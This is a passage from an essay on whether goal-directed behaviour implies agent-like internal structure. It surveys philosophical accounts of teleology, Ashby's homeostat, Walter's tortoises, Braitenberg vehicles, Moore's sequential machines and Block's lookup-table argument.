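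Nagel rejected this response because nearly every process would then be goal-directed and the concept would be superfluous. Bedau adds that the response would assign the wrong goals to faulty systems. For example, a broken heating system that steadily holds a house at 40 degrees would have 40 degrees as its goal.

These arguments rely on a prior judgement about which systems have goals. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, doubts that this judgement picks out a natural kind, a category that exists independently of human classification. But even if we call the marble's behaviour goal-directed, the marble is a counterexample to inferring structure from behaviour, because it is plastic and persistent but has no world model, stored goal or way of choosing actions.

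### Repairs to the definition

Nagel's repair, adapted from Sommerhoff, was to require that the variables be independent, or "orthogonal". Within certain limits, any value of one variable must be compatible with any value of the others at the same moment. A goalkeeper's hands can be on the left while the ball is on the right. But when the marble is on the right side of the bowl, gravity and the slope can only push it left.

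Nagel's example of a system that meets the condition is a steam engine with a Watt governor. Two weighted arms spin with the engine and swing outwards as it speeds up, and a linkage then reduces the flow of steam. If someone disconnects the governor, any engine speed can occur with any spread of the arms. The spread depends on the speed only because an engineer connected the two. In the marble's case, in Nagel's view, the laws of motion alone fix the relation between its position and the force on it.

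Bedau complains that Nagel did not make clear which variables have to be independent, and he tries several possibilities. One is that the system's behaviour need only depend on at least two independent variables. An ordinary pendulum fails this test, but a pendulum hanging from a rubber band passes, because the local temperature changes the band's length independently of gravity. A pendulum hanging from a balloon also passes, because changes in air pressure move the balloon up and down, and the force of gravity on the bob varies with height. Yet neither is any more goal-directed than an ordinary pendulum.

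Temperature and air pressure do not push the bob back to its resting place, so one might require two independent restoring forces. The kidneys and muscles would meet this condition, but so would a pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet underneath. One could then require the forces to be coordinated. That excludes the magnetic pendulum, but it also excludes the kidneys and muscles, because each responds directly only to the water in the blood, not to the other.

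Another possible condition is that the disturbing forces be independent of the restoring forces. This rules out all these pendulums, but also most real goal-directed systems, since persistence requires restoring forces that match the disturbances. After Andrew Woodfield criticised his earlier position, Nagel added an exception for any match that the system itself brings about. Bedau replies that the bowl qualifies for the exception. If someone shatters the bowl, moving the marble no longer produces a force that returns it, so the match depended on how the system was built, as it did in the steam engine.

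However, shattering a bowl isn't quite like disconnecting a governor. The disconnected governor can still spread its arms to any angle while the engine runs at any speed. Without the bowl, the marble sits on a flat surface, where the restoring force is zero at every position and so no longer varies. A stricter condition, which the governor meets but the bowl does not, would require that someone could cut the connection between disturbance and response and leave both free to vary as before. But an observer can't apply this condition just by watching the engine run, and has to find the linkage and disconnect it.

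The last condition Bedau considers is that the causal connection between disturbance and response must not be simple and direct. His counterexample is a pendulum with a rubber band, a balloon and an electromagnet. It hangs from the bob of a second pendulum, and the length of the band depends on the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge. The causal connections are very indirect, but the pendulum still has no goal.

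Other philosophers required a negative feedback mechanism, which returns the definition to the signal paths of the 1943 paper. Like Nagel's repair, this adds a condition on how the system is built. The marble satisfies plasticity and persistence, so each attempt to exclude it relies on facts about parts and connections. Nagel remarked on a similar pattern in the history of science, in a passage that Patrick Suppes quotes in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures*. Scientists had classed some systems as teleological, he said, and then reclassified them as they learned more about the physics of their mechanisms.

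Bedau gives up on such conditions and proposes that the marble lacks a goal because its behaviour is of no value to anything. He imagines a creature with a marble and bowl as its organ of balance. The marble moves exactly as before, but its motion now benefits the creature, so it is part of a goal-directed system. If Bedau is right, a complete description of the marble and bowl would not settle whether they serve a goal, because that depends on whether anything benefits. His proposal may capture how people use the word "goal", but it does not help anyone predict behaviour. A lost homing torpedo may benefit nobody once its navy has ceased to exist, but it will still turn towards the next loud ship.

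### Goals never reached

Israel Scheffler's objections, in *The Anatomy of Inquiry* (1963), concern animals that clearly have goals. In one example, a dog trapped in a cave paws at a door that never opens. On Braithwaite's account, an observer attributes a goal to behaviour because similar behaviour has led to that outcome before. If pawing has never opened a door, the observer has no such record. The problem is worse when the goal doesn't exist, as when chemists search for a nonexistent element. No path leads to the element, so their search can't be plastic, and the element sends no signals that could guide a feedback loop.

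Scheffler asks how anyone could tell what the goal is if Braithwaite dropped the requirement of success. A cat crouches in front of a mousehole and nothing comes out. The cat may be waiting for a mouse, but its crouching is also consistent with other goals, such as getting a bowl of cream.

The natural reply, which Woodfield considered in *Teleology* (1976), is to appeal to what would have happened in other circumstances. If a mouse had appeared, the cat would have gone after it, and if the door had opened, the dog would have left. Sommerhoff's definition already relied on such counterfactuals, and Nagel also used them to describe the kidneys.

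Tugby argues that this reply runs into difficulties familiar from attempts to define dispositions such as fragility. The philosopher C. B. Martin imagined a wire attached to a machine that cuts the power the instant a conductor touches the wire. The wire is live, but no current would flow if a conductor touched it. Similarly, the cat's owner might offer it salmon just as the mouse appears. The cat would ignore the mouse, although it had been waiting for one.

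One could also require that the cat keep the relevant psychological and physical properties long enough to catch the mouse. This handles the salmon case, but not outside interference. A bird of prey may be trying to kill its prey but only wound it, because strange shadows always disorient the bird. Its behavior would then suggest that its goal is to wound. The cream also remains a problem, because the cat would persistently pursue a bowl of cream if one appeared, even if it was crouching there for a mouse.

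Woodfield considered a more general proviso, that the behaviour would have reached the goal if no obstacles had been present. Tugby points out that nobody could list every possible obstacle. If "obstacle" covers anything that would prevent the outcome, the proviso means only that the outcome would occur unless something stopped it. That is true of any behaviour and any outcome, so it can't identify a goal.

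Tugby does not claim to have proved that every such definition must fail, but he takes the difficulties as a reason to explore the idea that goal-directedness is a real power of a system. On this view, the power explains what the system would do, but having the power is not just a matter of what the system would do. This avoids the circular definitions, but an observer still has to find out which power the cat has.

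What the cat would do is still useful evidence for that purpose. The cream example shows only that the cat would accept cream, not that it is crouching there to get some. An experimenter could block the mousehole while the cat watches. If the cat then leaves, its crouching depended on the hole. This suggests that it was waiting for a mouse rather than cream, though it might have been waiting for anything that could come out.

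### Inner states

Woodfield divided theories of teleology into externalist ones, which define it by outward features of behaviour, and internalist ones, which define it by a state inside the system. He was an internalist. According to Okasha, Woodfield held that the core concept of having a goal involves wanting something, and that a broader concept covers any process caused by an inner state sufficiently like wanting. On this view, the cat's goal is a mouse if it crouches because it wants one, even if no mouse ever comes.

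Nagel objected that a tadpole's development into a frog is clearly goal-directed, although nothing in the tadpole's genetic material resembles a desire or belief. Okasha finds this persuasive, but thinks Woodfield may still be right that talk of goals in biology involves some anthropomorphism. For machines, Frederick Adams suggested in 1979 that the setting of a thermostat's dial represents its target temperature, even if the room never gets that warm. Critics replied that a thermostat is too simple to literally represent anything.

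Nagel also rejected the biologist Ernst Mayr's view that a goal-directed process is one controlled by an evolved internal program, partly because people judge whether a process has a goal without observing any program. Okasha answers that this confuses what makes a process goal-directed with how people can tell that it is. Plastic and persistent behaviour might be good evidence of a program without being what makes a process goal-directed. On an internalist theory, though, how behaviour relates to structure is an empirical question, and the marble shows that the evidence can mislead.

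### Markers and mistakes

Two recent accounts give failure a larger role. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, require that an action begin in relation to a goal, compensate for disturbances on the way, and end in a meaningful manner. Like Russell, they include both stopping after success and persisting after failure, but they also allow an animal to abandon a goal coherently. An observer may find it hard to distinguish abandoning a goal from merely being stopped, as a marble is when friction holds it halfway down a rough bowl.

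*Mistakes in action* (Hill, Oderberg and colleagues, 2025) starts from a formula in Nagel's later work that a part's function presupposes that the whole system is directed to some goal to which the part contributes. The paper adds that the system must act on its environment, and that its actions can be correct or mistaken. A blood clot, for example, must form in the right place, at the right time and at the right size. Failure is not a problem for this account, because an action can have a goal and still go wrong.

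Their other addition is the "marker", a physical sign that an organism responds to in place of the thing that matters. Platelets, the cell fragments that begin a clot, respond to a short sequence of amino acids on collagen, a protein that an injury exposes, rather than to the injury itself. An animal likewise stops eating partly because its stomach has stretched. If it waited until the food had nourished its tissues, which takes hours, it would eat far too much. Hill and colleagues call x a marker for y if the organism directs its behaviour towards y, x is a feature of y or regularly accompanies it, and the organism could use x to achieve its goal.

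A marker is distinct from what it indicates, so it can be present when the thing it indicates is absent. Platelets respond to the same amino acids on a fatty deposit in an artery, where there is no injury, and the resulting clot can block the vessel. Flies are attracted to a Venus flytrap because it smells like food. Such mistakes are evidence about a system's structure because they show which signal it uses.

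The definition is circular, however, because it already mentions behaviour directed towards y. Hill and colleagues can use survival to define what counts as a mistake for an organism, but a machine has no such standard. A torpedo that follows a noisemaker instead of a ship seems to have made a mistake. If someone fixes a magnet to the side of a bowl, a steel marble may come to rest beside it instead of at the bottom, but nobody would call that a mistake. Their paths alone do not show the difference. An observer must already know that the torpedo's goal was the ship to call its turn a mistake.

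## Ashby's homeostat and other simple machines that look purposeful

If someone turns a bowl over, the marble in it rolls out and doesn't come back. In the 1940s Ashby, a psychiatrist, built the homeostat, a machine that could recover from a comparable change by altering its own connections. He wanted to know how a nervous system could be a mechanism and still learn behaviour that keeps an animal alive. In *Design for a Brain* (1952), he tried to deduce what sort of mechanism this requires.

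### How the homeostat works

The homeostat has four units, each with a pivoted magnet on top. Each unit sends out a current roughly proportional to its magnet's angle from the central position. This current flows to a coil in each of the four units, including its own, and the coils push the magnets. Every movement therefore changes the currents, which then change the movements. Each of the sixteen connections has a direction and a strength. Depending on these settings, the magnets either settle at the centre and return there when someone pushes them aside, or drive one another further and further out.

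Each unit also has a stepping switch with 25 positions, which can take over the settings of its incoming connections. Ashby took the values at these positions from a published table of random numbers. When a magnet swings about 45 degrees from the centre, a relay closes and the unit's switch moves from position to position until the magnet comes back. Together, the four switches have 25⁴, or 390,625, possible arrangements.

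Ashby called the quantities that an organism must keep within limits to survive, such as body temperature, "essential variables". In the homeostat, the angles of the magnets serve as the essential variables. An organism's switches would have to act well before an essential variable reached a fatal value, so Ashby placed the switching point between the normal range and the fatal limit.

Ashby called a system of this kind "ultrastable". Its behaviour follows fixed laws, but some of its variables stay constant until the system reaches certain critical states, and then jump to new values. Each jump changes how the other variables behave, and the jumps continue until the system settles into behaviour that avoids the critical states. Di Paolo (2006) explains ultrastability in terms of two types of disturbance. The existing wiring can correct the first type, such as a push on a magnet. The second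 type, such as a reversed connection, makes the old correction harmful, so the machine has to reorganise itself.

### Reversed connections

In Ashby's simplest demonstration, a single unit fed its output back into itself and returned its magnet to the centre after a push. Ashby then reversed the connection. The feedback drove the magnet past its limit, the switch moved, and the first new position happened to work. When he reversed the connection again, the switch went through three positions that failed before reaching one that worked.

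With two units, the machine could make up for a change in one connection by changing another. Let x and y be the angles of the two magnets. Suppose that each magnet tends to return to the centre by itself, that Ashby sets the effect h of the first on the second by hand, and that a switch sets the effect u of the second on the first. In simplified form,

rate of change of x = −x + uy, rate of change of y = hx − y.

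The magnets settle if the product uh is less than 1 and run away if it is greater than 1. With h = 2 and u = −2, the product is −4 and they settle. If Ashby reverses h to −2, the product becomes 4 and they run away. The switch then moves, and if it reaches u = 2, the product is −4 again. Ashby recorded that after he reversed one connection by hand, the switch reversed the other.

Ashby also tried a complication he thought of only after building the machine. He joined two of the magnets with a light glass fibre, so that they had to move together. The system became unstable, and the switches changed settings until it was stable with the fibre in place. When he removed the fibre, the system became unstable again, because the new settings depended on the fibre and the machine had kept no record of the old ones.

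Ashby compared the homeostat to an automatic pilot. An ordinary automatic pilot connected to the ailerons the wrong way round makes a small roll worse, and keeps doing so. An ultrastable pilot would change its connections until it levelled the aircraft. Ashby wrote that one could safely connect such a pilot at random. This is optimistic, because the pilot would have to find a good setting before the aircraft crashed. But the homeostat meets Perry's condition for acting because of a result. It keeps a response only if it works, whereas Levine's rewired thermostat goes on cooling a cold room.

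### Whether the search makes it an agent

According to the informal argument for world models, a system that keeps succeeding after rewiring, as the homeostat does, must keep track of which mechanism does what. The homeostat does this in one sense, because its switch position carries some information about h, the connection that Ashby controls. If the switch has come to rest at u = 2, an engineer can infer that h is not 2, because otherwise the magnets would have run away. But no part of the machine uses this information to predict anything. The switch may also stop at u = 0.2, which works whether h is 2 or −2 and so doesn't show which it is. If a model has to track or predict the environment, the homeostat is therefore a counterexample to the inference from adaptation to a world model. Conant and Ashby later used "model" in a broader sense in the good regulator theorem.

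The homeostat has no planner either. A planner in Wentworth's sense could take on other goals, but the homeostat's only goal is the one Ashby built into its relays. It can't evaluate an arrangement without putting it into effect and being subject to the result, which also makes it hard to classify under the later distinction between selection and control.

While the homeostat is running, each switch steps through a fixed list, so the search is not random. The randomness came from the table Ashby used to make the list. According to Complexity Digest's *Principles of the self-organizing system* (2022), Ashby attributed all the novelty in the machine's adaptation to this randomisation rather than to an innate capacity for autonomous change.

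Ashby pointed out that an observer who counts the switches as part of the system sees it follow the same laws throughout. The four magnets and four switches together eventually come to rest, much like the marble. In the second edition of "Design for a Brain" (1960), Ashby wrote that all isolated systems with fixed laws move towards equilibrium. The notebook page *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972* calls this an overstatement, since some chaotic systems never settle.

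The two still differ in structure. Someone can disconnect a switch from its magnet and leave both free to move, which is the test that the steam engine's governor passed and the bowl failed. The homeostat has one feedback loop that corrects errors and another that replaces the first when it fails. It is more organised than a thermostat, but much less organised than an agent with a model, stored values and a planner.

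### Ashby's claim that organisms must be ultrastable

Ashby believed that ultrastability was necessary for adaptation. His argument starts with a pharmacologist who finds that a drug slows a frog's heart in every test on one day and speeds it up in every test the next morning. Something must have changed overnight, but it must have stayed constant during each set of tests, or the results would have been irregular. Ashby concluded that the system contains a "step-function", a variable that holds one value for a time and then jumps to another.

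This is an inference from behaviour to structure, but it establishes very little structure. Ashby defined a step-function only by how a variable behaves, and he allowed a group of variables to count as one. A planner that revised its model of the world overnight would therefore contain a step-function too.

To get from step-functions to ultrastability, Ashby assumed that the organism adapts by trial and error. It makes trials only when something is wrong, each trial is merely different from the last, not better, and the process stops at the first success. But this assumes much of what he wanted to prove, and his opening example fits it only loosely. The biologist H. S. Jennings had released red grains over *Stentor*, a single-celled pond animal that lives in a tube. It bent aside, reversed the water current that carried the grains, then contracted into its tube, and finally left the tube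 and swam away. It usually tried bending before reversing the current, and both before contracting, which stops it from feeding. A switch with random settings would be as likely to start with the most disruptive response as with the least disruptive.

### The argument from speed

Ultrastability saves the machine's designer work. Ashby estimated that an ordinary linear system with a thousand variables needs at least a thousand correct adjustments to be stable, while the designer of an ultrastable one has to specify only about six things. But the machine has to find the other settings by trial, which can take a very long time.

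In the second edition, Ashby explained the problem with a row of wheels. Each wheel stops at either A or B, and the task is complete when every wheel shows A. Suppose there are 1,000 wheels, each with an even chance of stopping at A, and one spin takes a second. The average time to complete the task depends on whether wheels that stop at A can stay there while the others are spun again.

| Procedure | Average number of spins | Average time |
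|---|---|---|
| Spin all the wheels, and start again unless every one shows A | 2¹⁰⁰⁰ | about 10²⁹³ years |
| Spin one wheel until it shows A, then go on to the next | 2,000 | about 33 minutes |
| Spin all the wheels, then respin only those that show B | about 11 | about 11 seconds |

Animals with large nervous systems adapt in much less than 10²⁹³ years. Ashby inferred that they must be able to keep a partial success while they work on the rest, and that their parts therefore can't all affect one another all the time. He rejected the idea, common among physiologists, that more cross-connections are always better. The first edition had already argued that an adaptive system needs many variables that stay constant for stretches of time, because these can temporarily isolate one part from another. In *Volume 20 of W. Ross Ashby's Journal* (1956), Ashby noted that he had proved the learning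 parts must be separate, and he considered this proof better than the one in the book.

This argument has the same form as Altair's sketch, but with a limit on time instead of policy length. It is also more informative than the argument about the frog's heart, because it excludes a large class of machines that would eventually adapt.

Speed is evidence of separate parts only if the system searches blindly, with neither useful information about its errors nor a ready-made answer. A device that could measure how far each wheel was from A could turn all 1,000 to the right place at once, and a device whose maker had set the wheels correctly would not need to search.

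The task must also allow partial successes, and Ashby's example of chewing shows that not all tasks do. The same tongue movement is right when the teeth are parting and wrong when they are about to meet, so the tongue's movement can't be learned first and the jaw's afterwards. *Adaptation in the multistable system*, a chapter of the second edition, therefore distinguishes environments whose parts affect one another strongly from those whose parts interact only weakly. The argument from speed applies best to the second kind.

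Even where the argument works, it doesn't show that the system has the structure of an agent. Ashby's separate parts could all be small homeostats, each with its own limit and switch, rather than a world model and a search process.

### Walter's tortoises

IEEE Spectrum's *Meet Roomba's Ancestor* reports that William Grey Walter, a neurophysiologist in Bristol, nicknamed the homeostat *Machina sopora*, the sleeping machine. The name suits it because it stays still until something disturbs it, whereas Walter's own robots, which he called tortoises, explored their surroundings. He built the first two tortoises, Elmer and Elsie, in the late 1940s. Holland's *The first biologically inspired robots* (2003) explains that Walter wanted to test whether complex behaviour depends less on the number of brain cells than on the connections between them. Each tortoise had the equivalent of two nerve cells.

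A tortoise has three wheels. One motor drives it forward, and another can turn the front wheel to face in any direction. A light sensor above the front wheel always faces the same way as the wheel. *The Design of M. Speculatrix* (Walter, 1953) describes how two amplifying valves and two relays control the motors.

| Condition | Steering motor | Driving motor | Visible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darkness | full speed | half speed | wanders in loops |
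| Moderate light | off | full speed | heads towards the light |
| Intense light | half speed | full speed | veers away |
| Shell touches something | alternates between full and half speed | alternates between half and full speed | turns and pushes until free |

Walter described the tortoise's behavior in psychological terms. If the tortoise starts midway between two equal lights, its rotating sensor detects one before the other, so the tortoise goes to one of them first instead of hesitating. Walter called this free will, in the sense of unpredictability. The tortoise also carries a small lamp that goes out when the sensor detects light. In front of a mirror, the sensor detects the lamp's reflection and the lamp goes out, but then there is no reflection to detect, so the lamp comes on again. The tortoise flickers and jigs, and Walter wrote that a biologist who saw an animal do this would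 be justified in crediting it with self-recognition.

Holland compared such descriptions with photographs in which candles on the tortoises' backs had traced their paths. In one, Elsie approaches a lamp and circles it at a distance. According to the original description, she was seeking the best level of light and was repelled by excessive brightness. Holland points out that she would also have circled if she had kept losing sight of the lamp and finding it again, without ever entering the state for intense light. So even someone with a complete circuit diagram couldn't tell from the path which mechanism produced it. In the mirror photograph, Elsie seems to be approaching a reflection and bumping into the glass. The candle stays lit and is much brighter than her lamp.

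Recharging was supposed to be the tortoises' most purposeful behaviour. A bright lamp stood in their hutch beside a charger. As a tortoise's battery ran down, its amplifiers weakened, so the lamp would stop repelling it and it would go in to recharge. The tortoise had no gauge for its battery and no stored goal of staying charged, though an onlooker might think it knew it was hungry. Holland found photographs of Elsie entering the hutch, but no record of the whole cycle succeeding. Walter admitted that most of the tortoises, if left to themselves, would "perish by the wayside".

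Walter did not think that finding a feedback loop was enough to identify its purpose. His example in *The Development and Significance of Cybernetics* was the float that shuts off the water in a lavatory cistern. The float controls the water level, but the water level also controls the float, so the flow of water might be a device for positioning the float. Walter wrote that choosing between these two purposes requires prior knowledge or experimental evidence about what the cistern is for.

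### Braitenberg's vehicles

Walter considered giving the tortoise two light sensors instead of a rotating one. He thought this would make it a better missile but a worse animal, because someone would have to aim it roughly at its target and it could no longer choose between equal lights. Valentino Braitenberg described machines much like this two-sensor design in *Vehicles: Experiments in Synthetic Psychology* (1984), a book of thought experiments.

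One of Braitenberg's vehicles has a light sensor on each side at the front and a motor for each of its two rear wheels. Each sensor is wired to the motor on the opposite side, and more light makes that motor run faster. If a lamp stands ahead and to the left, the left sensor might receive 5 units of light and the right sensor 3. The right wheel then turns at speed 5 and the left wheel at speed 3, so the vehicle turns left, towards the lamp. It speeds up as the light gets stronger, and hits the lamp. Braitenberg called this vehicle aggressive. If each sensor is instead wired to the motor on its own side, the left wheel turns faster and the vehicle, which Braitenberg called a coward, turns away from the lamp and slows down as the light fades.

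Anyone who knows the wiring can quickly work out this behaviour, but it is much harder to watch a vehicle charge at lamps and infer two crossed wires. *Braitenberg Vehicles*, a page that introduces a computer simulation of the machines, says that Braitenberg called this the "law of uphill analysis and downhill invention". Robohub's *Simple robots, complex behaviors* (2015) quotes his related remark that "When we analyze a mechanism we tend to over estimate its complexity."

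The comparison slightly favours the inventor, who can connect some wires and accept whatever behaviour results. Someone who has to build a machine with a particular behaviour must also search for a design, and the search may be long. But Braitenberg is right that an analyst has a further problem, because different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (Ashby, 1956) had treated this in general terms as the problem of the black box, a system studied only through its inputs and outputs. For example, a tortoise and a crossed-wire vehicle both head for a lamp. To tell them apart, an experimenter could place each midway between two equal lamps. The tortoise would go to one of them, while a perfectly symmetrical vehicle would receive equal signals and drive straight between them.

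### Narrow tasks

Critics reply that these machines cope only with narrow tasks, so they are poor evidence about what more general competence requires. The machines' limitations support this. A crossed-wire vehicle that can see a lamp over the top of a wall can't get round the wall to reach it. A tortoise can often get round an obstacle, but Walter acknowledged that it can't learn from experience. The homeostat can find new connections, but only to bring its magnets back to the centre.

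Later researchers combined some of these abilities. Swapping the wires of Braitenberg's aggressive vehicle permanently turns it into a coward, but Di Paolo built a light-seeking robot that adapts when someone swaps its left and right visual inputs. Its essential variables are the activity of its artificial neurons. Ashby had speculated about a mobile homeostat that would seek bright light, and *A Mobile Homeostat with Three Degrees of Freedom* (Battle, 2015) reports simulations in which a robot with the homeostat's architecture adapts to stay within range of a lamp.

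These robots can handle a change that would make a simple vehicle fail, but each still has only one goal. They show that seeking a goal, or even recovering from a reversed connection, doesn't require a world model and a planner. This doesn't refute Wentworth's or Altair's conjectures, which concern systems that succeed against much more varied difficulties. But a tortoise's failures don't prove that a more capable machine would need a planner. An engineer could keep adding a reflex for each situation in which the tortoise failed, although the number of reflexes might soon become unmanageable.

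## Black boxes and lookup tables

A robot tortoise with a separate reflex for every history of signals it could receive would be a lookup table. Until its entries ran out, the table could match the behaviour of any planner, and no experiment on inputs and outputs could tell the two apart. The 1956 volume *Automata Studies* brought together work on what experiments can reveal about a machine that can't be opened and work that used the lookup table to argue that behaviour alone can't show whether a machine thinks.

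### Moore's sequential machines

*Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines*, by Edward Moore, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, describes experiments on sequential machines, which have a finite number of states, inputs and outputs. A machine's present state determines its output, and its present state and the next input together determine its next state. The experimenter chooses the inputs and sees the outputs, but not the state. Two states are indistinguishable if every sequence of inputs produces the same outputs from both.

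Moore proved that for some machines, no single experiment can determine the starting state, even if every two of the machine's states are distinguishable and the experimenter knows its complete design. A four-state machine is enough to show this.

| State | Output | Next state after input 0 | Next state after input 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | D | C |
| B | 0 | A | C |
| C | 0 | D | D |
| D | 1 | B | B |

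If the output is 0 at the start, the state is A, B or C. The experimenter must begin with a 1 to tell A from C, because a 0 sends both to D, but must begin with a 0 to tell A from B, because a 1 sends both to C. Either first input therefore makes one of these distinctions impossible. Moore compared this to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, which limits how precisely anyone can know both the position and the momentum of a particle. An experimenter with two copies of the machine in the same starting state can avoid the problem by giving a 0 to one copy and a 1 to the other.

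If the experimenter doesn't know the design, the problem is worse. Moore proved that no finite experiment can single out one machine among all possible machines. Suppose someone feeds a thousand 0s and 1s into a box, and its output always shows whether the number of 1s so far is odd. The box may contain a machine that tracks only this, or one that also counts the steps and shows 0 forever after the thousandth. A test of two thousand steps would rule out the second machine, but not one that changes its behaviour at step 2,001.

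A limit on the number of states changes this. A machine with at most 100 states can't count a thousand steps. Moore showed that if the experimenter knows such a limit, and the machine can get from any of its states to any other, a finite experiment can identify the machine, apart from differences that no experiment could detect.

Moore's limit makes it possible to rule out hidden behaviour, but the experiment may still be impractically long. A lock that opens after 20 correct binary digits in a row, and goes back to the start after any wrong one, needs only 21 states, one for each number of correct digits so far, from 0 to 20. Until it opens, it behaves just like a permanently closed box, and someone who doesn't know the combination may have to try all 1,048,576 possible sequences to open it.

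### The smallest equivalent machine

Machines that behave identically may have different numbers of states. Calude, Calude and Khoussainov (1996), in *Deterministic Automata*, construct the smallest equivalent machine by merging all states that no experiment can tell apart. They prove that this machine is unique up to isomorphism, so any two smallest equivalent machines differ only in the names of their states.

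For example, a counter has four states, 0, 1, 2 and 3. An input of 1 moves it to the next state, and from 3 back to 0, while an input of 0 leaves it where it is. The counter outputs 0 in the even states and 1 in the odd ones. The first step in finding the smallest equivalent machine is to group the states by output, which gives {0, 2} and {1, 3}. The second is to check whether any input sends two members of a group to different groups. Neither input does, because 0 leaves every state unchanged and 1 takes both even states to odd states and both odd states to even ones. Each group therefore becomes a single state, giving a machine with two states, "even" and "odd".

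In other machines, some groups split and we have to repeat the check. Each round either splits a group or ends the procedure, and n states can't form more than n groups. So if two states of a machine with n states differ in behaviour, some sequence of at most n − 1 inputs shows the difference.

The four-state counter keeps track of whether the number of 1s is a multiple of four, but its output never depends on this. Someone could find this information by opening the counter, but not by experimenting on it. A device could contain a detailed map of the world that never affects what it does, and experiments on its behaviour would reveal nothing about the map.

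The counter, like any device that behaves as the two-state machine does, must be in different states after an odd and an even number of 1s, or it could not keep giving the right outputs. This resembles Nayebi's conclusion about which histories an agent's memory must distinguish. But it doesn't show how the device distinguishes them, or that the memory belongs to a model or a planner, since a lamp with a pull cord also tracks whether the number of pulls is odd or even and has neither.

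### Ashby's sealed box

Chapter 6 of Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, also from 1956, approaches the problem from the experimenter's side. The "black box" came from electrical engineering. For example, when a secret, sealed bombsight stopped working, someone had to decide without opening it whether it was worth sending back for repair. Ashby imagined an experimenter who moves the box's levers, reads its dials, and writes down both at each moment. He argued that everything the experimenter can learn about the box comes from rearranging this record.

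If the same lever position and dial reading always lead to the same next reading, the experimenter can turn the record into a table of transitions. If they don't, the experimenter can look for another variable to include. Ashby's example is a chemist whose results make no sense until he accounts for traces of chloride. The alternative is to give up on exact prediction and look for regularities in the averages.

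Ashby stated that behaviour determines a machine only up to isomorphism. He compared a heavy wheel, turned through a spring and slowed by liquid, with an electrical circuit containing an inductance, a resistance and a capacitance. With suitable settings, the same sequence of inputs produces the same readings from both, however long the experimenter continues. An experimenter who can't see the middle of each device can't tell from the readings which one contains the wheel.

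Even if the experimenter knows that a box is electrical, its internal connections remain undetermined. Suppose that current flows through a network only when switches X and Y are both closed. An engineer could produce this behaviour by connecting the two switches in series, either alone or with another contact that closes whenever X does. Shannon had proved that indefinitely many networks can produce any given behaviour.

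The phrase "up to isomorphism" is accurate only if the dials show the box's complete state. The four-state counter and the two-state parity machine produce identical records, but no renaming turns four states into two. Ashby calls this looser relation a "homomorphism", in which several states of a complex machine correspond to one state of a simpler one. An experimenter who sees only parity can recover the two-state machine, but can't tell how much more the box contains.

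Ashby also described tests that an experimenter can't repeat on the same system. An enemy mine that explodes during an experiment will not return to its earlier state, and neither will an animal that has learned something. A psychologist can usually start again with another animal of the same species, as Moore's experimenter does with a second copy of the machine.

### The dictionary and the uneconomical robots

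Claude Shannon and John McCarthy edited *Automata Studies*. Their preface discussed the test for machine thinking that Alan Turing proposed in 1950, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Shannon and McCarthy objected that someone could in principle build a machine with an arbitrarily chosen response to every possible combination of current and earlier inputs. The machine would merely look up each response in a "dictionary". With a suitable dictionary it would pass Turing's test, but it would not match our usual idea of thinking.

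Shannon and McCarthy suggested that a better definition of thinking would have to consider how the machine arrives at its responses. They compared this to the difference between two people who give the same answer, one by working it out and the other from memory. This is close to the distinction between structure and behaviour in the agent structure problem, although they were asking about thinking rather than goals.

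The preface referred to a paper by James Culbertson in the same volume, *Some Uneconomical Robots*. Culbertson described robots controlled by networks of idealised nerve cells, which could produce any desired relation between stimuli and responses if there was no limit on the number of cells. In principle, such a network can retain past signals by passing them along chains of cells that delay them. It can then have a separate cell for each complete history, connected to the response chosen for that history.

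These robots are a counterexample to the unrestricted claim that agent-like behaviour implies agent-like structure. For any behaviour that an agent shows over a limited period, some network of this kind behaves exactly the same way without predicting or comparing anything. Anyone defending the claim has to add a condition that excludes the network, or look for the agent outside it, as Garrabrant did with his clause about causal history.

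### Block's machine

The philosopher Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) used a similar machine to defend "psychologism", the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the internal processing that produces it. Turing's test relies on a human judge, and people are easily fooled. Block's example was Joseph Weizenbaum's program ELIZA, which imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words such as "father" and giving a stock response. Block therefore first strengthened the rival view by removing the judge and defining intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks, which a paralysed person can still have.

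Block's machine has it too. A large team of programmers lists every conversation that can be typed within an hour and has one party making only sensible remarks. To keep that party's replies consistent, the programmers might imagine what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the interrogator's next remark, the machine repeats the process with the conversations that begin with all three sentences, and it continues this way for the rest of the hour. Block concluded that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster".

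Block's argument rules out one kind of processing as intelligent but doesn't require any particular other kind. He imagined Martians who behave like humans but think by very different mechanisms, and thought it would be chauvinism to deny their intelligence. So even if he is right that a lookup table is no more intelligent than a toaster, it doesn't follow that all other systems that converse sensibly must have the same internal organisation.

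Block rejected the objection that every machine's intelligence comes from its programmers. He argued that a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems would have its own intelligence, whereas if the lookup table produces a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. He also wrote that the lookup-table machine would be just as unintelligent if it had come into existence by a cosmic accident, so his case did not depend on its history. A machine with that origin would be a counterexample to Garrabrant's conjecture, though an extremely improbable one, because there would be no agent in its past.

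*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply that calls Block's argument unsound, argues that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes. If its behaviour differs from a person's, the machine isn't an example of the same behaviour produced by a different structure. Block had considered one such difference, that a machine whose replies were recorded last year can't discuss this week's news, and replied that an intelligent castaway couldn't either. He also extended the example to a robot whose eyes deliver pictures made of black and white dots. Only a finite number of such pictures can occur in a finite time, so a table could cover sights as well as sentences. This would remove many differences in behaviour but make the table vastly larger.

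### How fast a table grows

Suppose a device receives one bit at each step. There are 2 possible histories after one step, 4 after two and 8 after three, and the table needs an entry for each. For 30 steps the total is

2 + 4 + 8 + … + 2³⁰ = 2³¹ − 2 = 2,147,483,646.

A machine that outputs parity needs two states, however long it runs.

| Steps | Entries in the table | States in the parity machine |
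|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,046 | 2 |
| 30 | 2,147,483,646 | 2 |
| 60 | 2,305,843,009,213,693,950 | 2 |
| 300 | about 4 × 10⁹⁰ | 2 |
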